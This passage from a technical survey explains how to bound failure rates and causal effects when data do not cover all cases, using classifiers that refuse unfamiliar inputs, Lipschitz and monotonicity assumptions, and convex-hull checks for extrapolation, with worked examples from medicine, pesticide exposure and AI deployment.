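Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved an early guarantee for such systems. Their method uses n labelled examples, for which the correct answers are known, and n unlabelled inputs from deployment. The deployment inputs can come from any distribution, and an attacker may even have chosen them. With high probability,

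P(system accepts a deployment input and gets it wrong) + P(system refuses an input like the labelled ones) ≤ ε.

The second term concerns inputs like the labelled ones because nobody can guarantee few refusals in deployment. If every input in deployment is of a new kind, the system may have to refuse them all.

The method first trains a classifier on the labelled examples. It then searches a fixed class of rules for a rival that agrees with the classifier on those examples but disagrees with it on many deployment inputs. The system refuses the inputs on which the two disagree, and the search repeats until no rival disagrees with the classifier on more than a small share of the inputs the system still accepts. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the correct rule belongs to the class and stays the same in deployment. The correct rule is therefore a possible rival, so the classifier can be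 wrong on only a small share of the accepted inputs.

The unlabelled inputs are essential because, without them, an attacker could find one input the classifier gets wrong and submit it endlessly. A filter that looks at each input separately could not detect this, but in a large batch of deployment inputs the repeats form a suspicious cluster. In one experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case letters and gave it a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. Most of the inputs the system refused were capitals, and it was highly accurate on those it accepted.

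The guarantee requires a lot of data. The VC dimension d measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. With n inputs of each type, the bound on the fraction of wrong answers is roughly 2√(8d ln(2n)/n). If d = 10 and n is a million, this allows wrong answers on up to 7% of deployment inputs. Reducing the bound to 0.1% would take about 7.5 billion inputs of each type. For some classes of rules, no method can improve on the general rate of √(d/n).

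The refusal rate in deployment exceeds the rate on inputs like the labelled ones by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. In the running example, it is 5% if the tested kinds occur in the same relative proportions in tests as in use.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole deployment

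*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets an algorithm reject an entire deployment instead of individual inputs. The algorithm needs labelled training examples and an unlabelled sample from deployment, and must meet two conditions. Soundness means that, if the algorithm accepts, its classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of deployment inputs, with high probability. Completeness means that it will probably accept if deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. Without completeness, an algorithm could satisfy soundness by always rejecting.

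One version compares simple statistics of the two sets of inputs, such as averages and correlations, and rejects if any differ too much. This works for some simple classes of rules, including small decision trees, when the training inputs follow certain standard distributions. Klivans and colleagues prove that for some other classes, the task takes far more computing time than ordinary learning.

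Completeness is of little use to the developer in the running example. Since 5% of deployment inputs are of new kinds, the two distributions differ, so the algorithm may reject the whole deployment.

Both guarantees can apply to inputs outside the covered region only because they assume something about the correct rule. If no rule in the class is exactly right, the error bound of Klivans and colleagues grows with λ, the smallest combined error that any single rule in the class achieves on training and deployment inputs. They prove that this dependence is unavoidable. A developer cannot determine λ from unlabelled inputs, because it depends on the correct answers in deployment. For a system that answers free-text questions, a developer would probably struggle to justify assuming a small λ for any manageable class of rules.

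### When unfamiliar inputs cannot be detected

Many filters must be trained without deployment inputs. Out-of-distribution detection means separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones after training only on familiar examples. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that in several settings no method can learn to do this, though they add that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

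Perfect detection is impossible if the same input can be either familiar or unfamiliar. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can be impossible even when no input can be both. Any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between the two, so an input slightly different from every example might be unfamiliar or might be a familiar kind that the sample missed.

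Detection becomes possible if we also assume that every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. A filter can then accept inputs within τ of an example and refuse the rest. This filter never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it refuses fewer familiar ones as the sample grows. Garov and Chaudhuri also give methods that work when the two kinds never coincide and the probability density of either kind changes smoothly. However, unless the developer knows a limit on how widely familiar inputs can spread, they cannot say in advance how many examples will be enough.

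The value of τ must come from outside the data, because familiar examples contain no information about how close the unfamiliar ones are. A gap between the two is plausible if a system for reading chest X-rays sometimes receives holiday photos by mistake. It is much less plausible for written requests, where changing a few words can turn a tested kind of request into an untested one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing filters may do well on benchmarks because they have convenient properties such as a gap. If so, a good benchmark score is weak evidence about how a filter will perform in deployments without a gap.

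### Adding a filter to the running example

A perfect filter would refuse the 5% of traffic that is untested kinds of input. The model would then fail on 0.1% of accepted inputs, or 0.095% of all traffic, and the developer would not need to know anything about u, the failure rate on untested kinds.

If the filter lets through a share r of the untested inputs, and the model fails on every one that gets through, failures make up 0.00095 + 0.05r of all traffic. The table applies to a filter that never refuses a tested kind of input.

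| Untested inputs let through | Traffic refused | Highest failure rate, all traffic | Highest failure rate, accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.095% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.95% | 0.145% | 0.153% |
| 1 in 10 | 4.5% | 0.595% | 0.623% |
| All | 0% | 5.095% | 5.095% |

A filter that catches 90% of the untested inputs reduces the worst-case failure rate from 5.095% to 0.595%, which is still more than six times the rate with a perfect filter. To keep failures below 0.1% of all traffic, the filter would have to catch 99.9% of the untested inputs.

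The developer doesn't know r, because measuring it requires a sample of untested inputs. Deployment records can help even if nobody checks the model's answers. Suppose the developer examines 3,000 randomly chosen accepted inputs and finds that all belong to tested kinds. The developer can then be 95% confident that untested kinds make up less than 0.1% of accepted inputs, so the failure rate on accepted inputs is at most about 0.2%. This conclusion holds only if reviewers can recognise untested kinds and the mix of inputs stays the same.

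Refusals also leave some users without a prediction, and those users may come mainly from one group. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method when the training data underrepresent some people. Their example is gender-classification software that makes many more mistakes on dark-skinned faces. Refusing to classify those faces would reduce the error rate, but the researchers recommend collecting more diverse data, even at greater expense, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

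## Bounds from assuming that outcomes change gradually

Worst-case bounds treat all uncovered cases alike. If a drug trial enrolled nobody over 70, the bounds allow the same outcomes for a 71-year-old as for a 95-year-old, even if the trial included hundreds of 70-year-olds. Most doctors would expect a 71-year-old to fare much as 70-year-olds do. Researchers can build this expectation into the bounds by assuming a limit on how quickly average outcomes change with characteristics such as age. The bounds are then narrow near the data and widen farther away. Unlike trimming, this approach gives bounds for the whole original population, and it requires no exact formula for the outcome.

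### The Lipschitz condition

Write μ(x) for the average outcome, under the treatment in question, of cases with characteristics x, and d(x, x′) for the distance between two kinds of case. The function μ satisfies a Lipschitz condition with constant L if

|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′) for every x and x′.

The Lipschitz constant L caps how much the average outcome can change per unit of distance. The condition must apply to averages because two nearly identical patients can have opposite outcomes by chance. As Khan and colleagues point out, a large dataset will eventually contain such pairs, so a cap on individual outcomes would be very hard to satisfy.

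If x is uncovered and x′ is covered, the data give μ(x′), and rearranging the condition gives a range for μ(x):

μ(x′) − L × d(x, x′) ≤ μ(x) ≤ μ(x′) + L × d(x, x′).

Suppose a hospital gives a drug to patients aged 60 or under and to patients aged 70 or over, but to nobody in between. Survival with the drug is 80% at age 60 and 74% at age 70, and doctors are confident that it changes by at most one percentage point per year of age. A 64-year-old is four years away from the 60-year-olds, so survival with the drug at 64 is between 76% and 84%. The 70-year-olds are six years away and give a range of 68% to 80%. Both ranges contain the true value, so it must be between 76% and 80%, a range half as wide as the one from the 60-year-olds alone.

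With many covered cases, the same reasoning gives

max [ μ(x′) − L × d(x, x′) ] ≤ μ(x) ≤ min [ μ(x′) + L × d(x, x′) ],

where the maximum and minimum run over all covered x′. No narrower range follows from the condition, because a function that takes the lowest permitted value at every uncovered point satisfies the condition itself, and so does one that takes the highest. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, the analyst can also cut the range off at those limits. A very large L then gives the worst-case bounds again, and an L of zero means that the average outcome is the same everywhere.

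### Evaluating a policy that takes new actions

Khan and colleagues use this condition for off-policy evaluation, where a new policy sometimes takes an action that the old policy never took in such cases. To find the lowest possible contribution of the uncovered region, they give each recorded case i a number tᵢ, which represents the average outcome of the action in cases like that one. They then solve the following problem:

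minimise (1/n) × Σ tᵢ π(xᵢ) over the uncovered cases,

subject to |tᵢ − tⱼ| ≤ L × d(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair of cases, and tᵢ = μ̂(xᵢ) for every covered case.

Here π(xᵢ) is the probability that the new policy takes the action, and μ̂ is an estimate of the average outcome from the covered cases. Maximising the same sum gives the upper end. Both problems are linear programs, meaning that their objective and constraints are linear. Computers can solve them, but 10,000 cases make about 50 million pairs, each of which adds a constraint.

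Most of this work turns out to be unnecessary. Let A be a covered case, and let B and C be uncovered ones. Because of A, the value at B is at least μ(A) − L × d(A, B). If B takes that lowest value, C must be at least

μ(A) − L × d(A, B) − L × d(B, C).

But A also gives C a direct lower bound of μ(A) − L × d(A, C). The distance from A to C through B is never shorter than the direct distance, so the direct bound is always at least as tight. Comparing uncovered cases with each other therefore adds nothing to what the covered cases already imply about them. The analyst can apply the earlier formula to each uncovered case separately and average the results, weighting by the probabilities π(xᵢ). As the sample grows, this average converges to the narrowest range that the assumption allows.

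Khan and colleagues tried the method on two real datasets, creating the overlap problem themselves so that they could compare the ranges with the truth. The first contains 1,299 records about yeast, each with eight measurements between 0 and 1 and one of four labels. A policy guesses the label, and the outcome is 1 if the guess is correct. The new policy guesses at random with probabilities from a fitted model. The old policy uses the same probabilities, except that it never guesses a label whose probability is below 5%.

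With samples of 10,000 drawn from these records, the ranges for L = 3, 4 and 5 contained the true value or missed it by at most 0.01 in 97% to 98% of samples, compared with 99% for worst-case bounds. With samples of 1,000, these figures fell to 65% to 71%, and 75% for worst-case bounds, because the estimated ranges don't account for sampling error. When L was 1, the fitted outcomes in the covered region broke the condition in every sample of 3,000 or more, so the method gave no range. The values of L that worked were not very restrictive. When L is 5, the outcomes of two records that differ by 0.2 on a single measurement place no limits on each other.

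The second dataset records whether visitors to Yahoo's front page in May 2009 clicked on a featured article. Yahoo had picked the articles at random, so the full data have overlap. Khan and colleagues kept only the visits that were consistent with a more selective policy. Under this policy, users who scored above 0.5 on one characteristic saw a random article, and the others saw only articles from the more promising half. Khan and colleagues then estimated how policies with a lower cutoff would have performed. These policies show less promising articles to some users who would never see them under the selective policy.

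| Cutoff of the new policy | Data points without overlap | Reduction in width from worst-case bounds, with L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

The relative gain is largest when the new policy is most like the old one, because the uncovered users are then closest to covered ones. An L of 1 is again a fairly weak assumption, since it doesn't limit how much outcomes can differ between two users at opposite ends of one characteristic. Much of the gain probably comes from lowering the upper bound, because few visitors click on any article, whereas worst-case bounds allow for every uncovered visitor clicking. A model fitted to the covered visits and applied to everyone overestimated how well the new policies would do.

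Estimating these ranges precisely takes a lot of data. Khan and colleagues prove that, with k covariates and n observations, the typical error of even the best method can shrink as slowly as n to the power −1/(k + 2). With five covariates, halving the error could take 128 times as much data, compared with four times as much in ordinary problems. The slow rate also rules out the standard formulas for confidence intervals.

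### Continuous treatments and the pesticide study

Koo and colleagues derive confidence intervals for policies that change the amount of a treatment, such as their 20% cut in pesticide exposure. The analyst first marks out a region where the data are plentiful enough to estimate outcomes. If the policy would move a person outside this region, the method picks a point inside it, called an anchor, and bounds the person's average outcome by

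(average outcome at the anchor) ± L × (distance to the anchor).

The nearest point in the region gives the narrowest range that any single anchor can give. Combining several anchors can narrow the range further, because each anchor yields a valid range and the true value lies in all of them, as with the 64-year-old. Koo and colleagues accept the wider range because its width is simple to interpret, depending only on L and on how far the policy moves people outside the region. Using a single anchor also makes a confidence interval feasible.

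The nearest anchor still causes a statistical problem. The nearest point to anything outside the region is on its boundary, and the boundary is infinitely thin, so the chance that a data point falls exactly on it is zero. The method would have to estimate average outcomes at places where there are no observations to reweight, and the usual theory of standard errors does not apply. Koo and colleagues therefore move each anchor slightly inward. The anchor for a point at distance r outside the region lies at a depth of

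ε × (1 − e^(−r/ε))

inside it, where ε is a small number that the analyst chooses. The depth is always less than ε, and points further outside have deeper anchors. The anchors now fill a thin layer that does contain data. The cost is a slightly wider range. With r = 1 and ε = 0.1, the distance to the anchor is 1.1, so the range is 10% wider. A smaller ε reduces this cost but leaves fewer observations in the layer. Koo and colleagues use several values of ε at once and widen the confidence interval to allow for this, much as Susmann and colleagues did with their thresholds.

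They applied the method to 259 women in an agricultural area of California. The data include each woman's exposure to seven classes of pesticide and whether she had hypertension at a later visit. Exposures to five of the classes were strongly correlated (0.70 to 0.88), so women with high exposure to one of these classes usually had high exposure to the others.

Reducing all seven exposures together largely preserves this pattern, and at least 97% of the mixtures stayed inside the region even with a 20% reduction. Reducing only neonicotinoids, one of the five related classes, breaks the pattern. A 5% reduction moved a quarter of the mixtures outside the region, and a 20% reduction moved nearly half.

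A standard analysis, which assumes overlap, implied that reducing neonicotinoids would lower the risk of hypertension. Its confidence intervals excluded zero at every size of reduction. Koo and colleagues set L to 0.15, which let the probability of hypertension change by at most 15 percentage points per standard deviation of distance. Their intervals included zero for reductions of 5% or more. For smaller reductions the intervals excluded zero, but the effects were negligible. The apparent benefit of larger reductions therefore depended on the fitted model's predictions for mixtures that no woman in the study had.

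This result is a warning about the standard analysis, not evidence that neonicotinoids are harmless, since a range that includes zero may also include large effects. The choice of region also matters. Koo and colleagues drew it around all the observed mixtures within each of three education groups and counted everything in between as covered. With eight dimensions (seven pesticides and the mother's age) and fewer than 100 women per group, much of that space must be empty. Their theory of confidence intervals also does not apply to a region drawn once from the full sample. Using a version that the theory does apply to gave intervals 4 to 28 times as wide.

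The Lipschitz condition can also help when there is unmeasured confounding. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) bounds the effects of continuous treatments by assuming that outcomes change gradually with the amount of treatment. It also assumes a limit on how sharply the probability of receiving each amount can change.

### Using the slopes in the data

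All these ranges require a value of L. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, replace it with the assumption that the outcome function is no more extreme outside the support than inside it. In its simplest form, the assumption limits the slope of the function in each direction. If m and M are the lowest and highest slopes in that direction anywhere in the support, the slope must stay between m and M everywhere else. A covered point x′ then implies that

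μ(x′) + m × d(x, x′) ≤ μ(x) ≤ μ(x′) + M × d(x, x′),

where m and M are the limits in the direction from x′ to x. As before, the analyst combines the ranges from all covered points.

Suppose that survival with a drug is 70% at age 70, the oldest age in the data, and that it falls by between 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points per year at younger ages. The assumption then bounds survival at age 80 between 62% and 66%. A Lipschitz constant of 0.8 points per year would give 62% to 78%, because it limits only the speed of change and allows survival to start rising with age. If survival fell by the same amount every year, m and M would be equal and the assumption would give a single value at age 80, found by extending the straight line. Pfister and Bühlmann also describe versions that limit higher derivatives, such as how quickly the slope changes.

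They tested the idea by predicting the dry mass of a tree's leaves from the area of its crown, and the age of an abalone from measurements such as length and weight. They sorted the trees by crown area and the abalone by length, divided each dataset into eight parts, and predicted each part from the other seven. Standard methods that aimed for prediction intervals with 80% coverage fell short on some of the held-out parts. The intervals based on slopes avoided this, though they were sometimes wider than necessary.

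This is evidence that the assumption can hold outside the training data, but Pfister and Bühlmann could obtain it only because they had data on the parts they left out. They say that any mathematical guarantee for extrapolation must depend on conditions that nobody can check. Their method still uses a constant, but the covered region determines it instead of the analyst. If outcomes change very little in the covered region, the method gives a narrow range everywhere, however different the uncovered region is.

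### Limiting the direction of change

Researchers sometimes know which way an outcome should move as treatment increases, but not how fast. Manski (1997), in *Monotone Treatment Response*, works out what follows if more treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse. This assumption applies to each person separately and does not restrict how people came to get their treatment. Under it, each person's observed outcome is a lower limit on their outcome at any higher dose and an upper limit on their outcome at any lower dose.

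In the earlier example where 70% of treated and 60% of untreated patients survived, the worst-case range for the effect ran from −0.48 to 0.52. If the treatment never harms anyone, the effect is between 0 and 0.52.

A second assumption can lower the upper limit of the range. In *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, Manski and Pepper (1998) consider the case where people who get more treatment would do at least as well, on average, as people who get less if both groups got the same amount. In the example, this would mean that doctors tend to treat the healthier patients. The treated patients' survival rate of 70% is then an upper limit on survival if everyone got the treatment, and the untreated patients' rate of 60% is a lower limit on survival if nobody did. Under both assumptions, the effect is between 0 and 0.10.

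The combination works even for outcomes without an upper limit, where worst-case bounds are uninformative. For example, if schooling never lowers anyone's wage, people with 12 years of schooling would earn at least their current average wage if they had 16. If people who stay in school longer would earn at least as much as others at any level of schooling, the 12-year group would earn at most the current average wage of people with 16 years. Manski and Pepper found fairly tight bounds on the returns to schooling in American data when they added an assumption about test scores that barely narrowed the bounds by itself. *Concave monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection* (2014) adds the assumption that each extra year of schooling raises wages by no more than the one before, and finds substantially lower upper bounds.

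Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, emphasise that the claim that an outcome increases with some variable can mean two things. People with higher test scores may earn more on average at every level of schooling, even if raising a person's score would not raise that person's wage, so each claim needs its own evidence.

For an uncovered group of patients, the relevant assumption is about how outcomes differ between groups. Khan and colleagues give the example of a medical risk score that ranks patients. If the risk of death never falls as the score rises, an uncovered patient's risk is at least that of any covered patient with a lower score and at most that of any covered patient with a higher score. The assumption gives both limits only if there are covered patients on both sides. If all the uncovered patients have higher scores than every covered patient,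 it gives only a lower limit on their risk.

An AI developer's untested inputs would often all be harder than the tested ones. If harder inputs never fail less often, the untested inputs fail at least as often as the tested ones. This gives a lower limit on their failure rate, but an upper limit would be more useful. Adding a Lipschitz condition would supply one, although Khan and colleagues show that uncovered cases can then constrain each other and their simple formula no longer gives the narrowest range.

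### The untested 5% with a limit on change

Suppose that the developer in the running example has a measure of distance between kinds of input, scaled so that the two most different kinds are 1 apart. All the tested kinds fail 0.1% of the time, and the untested kinds are on average 0.2 away from the nearest tested kind. The developer assumes a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, so the failure rate can differ by at most ten percentage points between any two kinds of input. The failure rate on untested kinds is then at most

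0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.021,

or 2.1%. The average distance is all that this calculation needs, because the limit increases in proportion to distance. The overall failure rate is at most

0.00095 + 0.05 × 0.021 = 0.002,

or 0.2%. The lower end remains 0.095%, since the untested kinds might never fail. In 100,000 uses, the developer can expect between 95 and 200 failures, whereas the worst-case bounds allowed up to 5,095. This settles the earlier comparison with an old system that fails 2% of the time, which worst-case bounds left open. With a constant of 1 instead of 0.1, the upper limit would be about 1.1%.

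Very strict safety requirements remain difficult to verify with these bounds. Suppose another developer, with the same distances, knew that the tested kinds of input never cause failures, and would accept at most one failure in a million uses. The Lipschitz constant would have to be 0.0001 or less, which means that the failure rates of the two most different kinds of input differ by at most 0.01 percentage points. A developer who could justify that assumption would already know almost everything the bounds are meant to establish.

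Pfister and Bühlmann's assumption would give an even more reassuring answer in the running example. All tested kinds fail at the same rate, so every slope in the data is zero, and the assumption implies that the untested kinds also fail exactly 0.1% of the time. The method therefore depends heavily on the covered region being varied enough to show how quickly the outcome can change.

### What the data reveal about the constant

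The data can show that a value of L is too low. If two covered cases are 0.1 apart and their average outcomes differ by 0.3, L must be at least 3. Khan and colleagues recommend using the steepest slope in the covered region as a minimum for L, and stress that outcomes may change much faster elsewhere. No amount of data from the covered region can establish a maximum slope for the uncovered region.

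Even the minimum depends on how the analyst estimates average outcomes. Decision trees give estimates that jump between values, which implies very steep slopes, while smoother methods imply gentler ones on the same data. A few noisy estimates can also produce a misleadingly steep slope. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* therefore uses a high percentile of the slopes instead of the maximum, and tries several values of L. Koo and colleagues used a similar benchmark to choose 0.15 for the pesticide study.

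Moderate errors in L may not matter much. In simulations, Koo and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time when they set L to half its correct value, and 93% of the time when they set it to a quarter. At a quarter, coverage fell below 95% in four of the six settings. But the simulations used only a few invented outcome functions, and the error could be far larger if the outcome jumps at the edge of the data.

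Jumps at the edge are a particular concern, since overlap often fails because somebody expected outcomes to be different, as with the frail patients in the invented hospital. Slopes among the patients whom doctors were willing to treat would be a poor guide to the others. The assumption of gradual change is more plausible when the gap in the data is unrelated to the outcome, for example because a clinic was closed or a survey skipped some ages.

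Koo and colleagues note that, outside the covered region, their bounds require the assumption to hold only between each uncovered point and its anchor, which is less than its definition implies. A pharmacologist may have good reason to assume a limit on the effect of a 5% change in dose without knowing anything about a tenfold change. Readers who doubt the limit can see its value and argue about it, which is harder when an assumption is implicit in a statistical model.

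### Choosing a measure of distance

A value of L is meaningless without a measure of distance, and the choice of measure is also an assumption. Suppose an uncovered patient is ten years older than one covered patient with the same blood pressure, and has higher blood pressure than another covered patient of the same age. Which covered patient is nearer depends on how many years of age count as much as one unit of blood pressure. Koo and colleagues put their variables on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation. This is a sensible convention, but a variable's spread in the sample need not reflect how much it affects the outcome.

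Plain distance can be too pessimistic as well. If survival depends only on age, a patient with an unusual eye colour and an unusual height may be far from everyone in the data, yet their survival may still be easy to predict. Pfister and Bühlmann's bounds adapt to this because they use a separate limit on the slope in each direction, and a direction in which the slope is always zero adds no width. In one of their simulations, predictions stayed accurate for only about half of the points when they ranked points by distance to the nearest observation, but for about three-quarters when they ranked them by the width of the bounds. The extra quarter consisted of points outside the support where the bounds were tight.

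Distances also grow with the number of covariates. If each covariate is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two random cases are typically about 0.9 apart with five covariates and about 4.1 apart with a hundred. At a distance of 4.1, even an L of 0.25 allows a failure rate to go from 0% to 100%. Recording more covariates to rule out confounding therefore widens these bounds, and it also makes overlap harder to achieve. Leaving covariates out of the distance brings the cases closer together but assumes that those covariates don't matter.

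Categorical characteristics cause a different difficulty. A common measure of distance counts the characteristics on which two cases differ, so a patient with a penicillin allergy is only one step from an otherwise identical patient without one. Khan and colleagues warn that L may have to be large for such measures, because the average outcome can differ greatly between neighbouring categories. If one step can change the outcome completely, the Lipschitz bounds are no better than worst-case bounds.

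Written inputs to an AI model have both problems. A developer could count the words that differ between two requests, but adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction. The developer could instead use another model to turn each request into a long list of numbers and measure the distance between the lists. This may reflect meaning better, but requests that are close by this measure may still differ in whatever makes the tested model fail. The developer can calculate the average distance of 0.2 from a sample of deployment inputs without checking any answers. The constant of 0.1 is a claim about how the model behaves across that distance, and whether real models behave so smoothly is an empirical question.

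## Point estimates from a model assumed to hold everywhere

Many researchers fit a model to the covered cases, assume that the same formula holds for everyone, and report a single estimate rather than bounds. Physicists do this very successfully. Pfister and Bühlmann give the example of measuring gravity in a laboratory and using the result to predict the energy needed to launch a rocket into space. Gravity is about 11% weaker at an altitude of 400 km, but this weakening would be hard to detect from measurements a few metres apart. Physicists can allow for it because they have a theory tested on falling objects, moons and planets. A model can support a conclusion far from the data if evidence from elsewhere supports its form. Pfister and Bühlmann contrast the gravity example with using a drug trial in adults to predict the effect on infants, where nobody fully understands the mechanism.

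Extrapolation may also be a practical necessity, as when a clinic has to choose a service for all its patients but the only trial enrolled men. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, point out that avoiding a decision about the women is still a decision. An explicit model is also easy to criticise, because a critic can dispute a particular equation or number. A clinic that applies the men's result to everyone also relies on a model, but an unwritten one, in which women respond exactly as men do.

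### How a linear model replaces overlap

Suppose that the average outcome is a linear function of the covariates for every case, covered or not:

μ(x) = xᵀβ = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ.

Here x lists the characteristics of a case, starting with a 1 to allow for an intercept, and β contains the unknown coefficients. If a new case is a weighted sum of observed cases, x = Σ wᵢxᵢ, then its average outcome is the same weighted sum of theirs:

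μ(x) = Σ wᵢ μ(xᵢ).

The new case x must lie in the span of the observed cases, meaning that it equals a weighted sum of them. This condition replaces overlap and is much weaker. The weights can be negative or greater than one, so the data need not contain anyone who resembles the new case.

Suppose that survival with a drug is 80% at age 60 and 74% at age 70, the oldest age in the data. The linear model represents a 90-year-old as the vector (1, 90), which equals 3 × (1, 70) − 2 × (1, 60), so it estimates survival at age 90 as 3 × 74 − 2 × 80 = 62%. A Lipschitz constant of one percentage point per year would instead give a range of 54% to 94%. At age 200, the linear model gives an impossible survival rate of −4%.

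The transplant example shows how much an estimate can depend on a model's form. Every critical patient got a new heart, and the other patients' risk of death was 25% with or without one. If the model assumes that a transplant changes everyone's risk by the same amount, it implies that the transplant made no difference to critical patients either, and the average effect is exactly zero. Worst-case bounds on the same data ran from −0.20 to 0.40. The estimate of zero depends on leaving out the term that would let the effect differ for critical patients. With that term included, a critical patient without a transplant is no longer in the span of the data, and the model gives no estimate of the average effect.

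Software gives little warning when treated people have no comparable untreated people. Li (2025), in *Fragility in Average Treatment Effect on the Treated under Limited Covariate Support*, notes that standard estimators still return a number in this case, but it no longer identifies a causal effect. In a well-known job-training dataset, nearly half of the groups of treated people had no comparable untreated people.

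Extrapolation works when the assumed model is correct. *Assessing the performance of population adjustment methods for anchored indirect comparisons* simulates two trials whose populations do not overlap at all. When the true relationship was linear, two regression methods gave unbiased estimates, while a weighting method could give none.

### What the standard error leaves out

Statistical packages report an uncertainty with each prediction. For a linear model, the variance of the predicted average at x is

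σ² xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where the matrix X has one row for each observed case and σ² is the variance of individual outcomes around their average. With a single covariate and an intercept, this becomes

σ² × [ 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ],

where x̄ is the mean of the covariate in the data. The variance grows with distance from the mean, so it looks like an allowance for the risks of extrapolating. But it measures only how much the prediction would vary if the researcher collected new data with fresh noise, provided that the linear form is correct. If the true average is xᵀβ + r(x), the formula contains nothing about the size of r at the new point.

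Two curves show how large this omission can be. They differ by less than 0.05 everywhere between 0 and 1.

| x | y = x | y = x + x(x − 0.5)(x − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

Suppose the second curve is the true one, and a researcher has 100 observations spread evenly between 0 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.2. The best-fitting straight line is then about y = 0.05 + 0.9x, which predicts 1.85 at x = 2. The formula gives a standard error of 0.11 there and a 95% interval from about 1.64 to 2.06, but the true value is 5. Checking the fit would probably not have helped, since a standard test for a cubic term would detect the curve only about one time in six.

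With 900 observations, the test would detect the curve's deviation from the straight line about four times in five. But a curve that deviates a third as much would then be as hard to detect as the original was with 100 observations, and it would still be 1 away from the line at x = 2. Unlimited data would reveal any deviation between x = 0 and x = 1, however small, but the true curve might still follow y = x exactly up to x = 1 and bend afterwards.

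### Checking how far a question is from the data

King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, define model dependence as the difference between the predictions of two models that fit the data about equally well. Let the models g₁ and g₂ agree at a point x* in the middle of the data, and let them satisfy Lipschitz conditions with constants L₁ and L₂. At a distance d from x*, each model can have moved away from the shared value by at most its constant times d. If they move in opposite directions, the gaps add up, so

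|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × d(x, x*).

This is an upper limit, so two models may still agree far from the data. Unlike a comparison of a few specifications, it also applies to models that nobody thought to try. King and Zeng conclude that searching for a better model is futile without better data, better theory or a different question, because a good fit near the data cannot show which model is right far from them.

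King and Zeng propose a check that does not require fitting any model. The convex hull of the data contains every case that is a weighted average of observed cases, with weights that are at least zero and add up to one. For one covariate, it is the interval from the lowest to the highest value. For two, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the data points. King and Zeng count any prediction outside the hull as extrapolation. The 90-year-old is outside, since one of the weights was −2. With many covariates, even listing the faces of the hull is impractical, but they show that a computer can quickly test whether a case lies inside by solving a linear program.

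King and Zeng applied the check to the effect of democracy, which many political scientists have studied. The data contained 5,814 observations, each of one country in one year. They considered turning every full democracy into an autocracy and every autocracy into a full democracy, with the other characteristics unchanged. Only 28.4% of the resulting cases were inside the hull. An autocratic Poland in 1990 was inside, because the data included autocracies that resembled Poland in other ways, but an autocratic Canada in 1996 was outside. The check uses only the covariates, so the result is the same whether a researcher is studying wars, growth or the collapse of states.

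A case can lie inside the hull and still be far from any data, for example in the middle of a ring of points. King and Zeng therefore also measure the share of observations near each case. For counterfactuals that changed autocracies into full democracies, on average only 2.4% of the data were nearby. Adding covariates can move cases out of the hull but not into it, so adjusting for more confounders makes the hull check harder to pass.

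A prediction outside the hull may still be correct, as in the rocket example. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a reply to critics, King and Zeng recommend their checks to researchers who are unsure of the model's form or whether it applies to the new cases. This recommendation seems right, and it covers most researchers outside the physical sciences.

### Flexible estimates extended by a spline

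A researcher can limit the error from a wrong model by extrapolating only where there is no alternative. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) developed a method for doing this in *Estimating Population Average Causal Effects in the Presence of Non-Overlap*, to study whether natural gas compressor stations raise cancer mortality. These stations keep gas moving through pipelines and can leak harmful chemicals, and regulators need to know their effect on the whole population.

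Their data covered 978 counties in and around the American Midwest, of which 291 had a station. They treated a propensity score as covered if more than ten counties with a station and more than ten without one had scores close to it. By this definition, 12% of counties had uncovered scores.

In the covered region, Nethery and colleagues used a sum of many small decision trees to estimate how each county would have fared with the opposite exposure, and thus the effect of a station there. Decision trees adapt well to complicated data but cannot continue a trend beyond it. So they fitted a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, to the estimated effects and extended it to the uncovered counties, assuming that trends in the effect continue there. They also made the uncertainty grow with distance. For every 0.1 by which a county's propensity score lies beyond the covered region, the variance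 of its effect increases by the full range of effects estimated inside that region.

The table gives the estimated effects on the change in mortality rates between 1980 and 2014, with 95% intervals. Positive numbers mean that stations are harmful.

| Cause of death | Covered counties only | Whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid cancer | 1.09 (0.13 to 2.04) | 0.99 (−0.31 to 2.24) |
| Leukaemia | 0.99 (0.01 to 1.96) | 0.91 (−0.36 to 2.21) |

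The estimates hardly changed when Nethery and colleagues included the uncovered counties, but the intervals widened to include zero. Even for the covered counties alone, neither effect was statistically significant under one alternative definition of the covered region.

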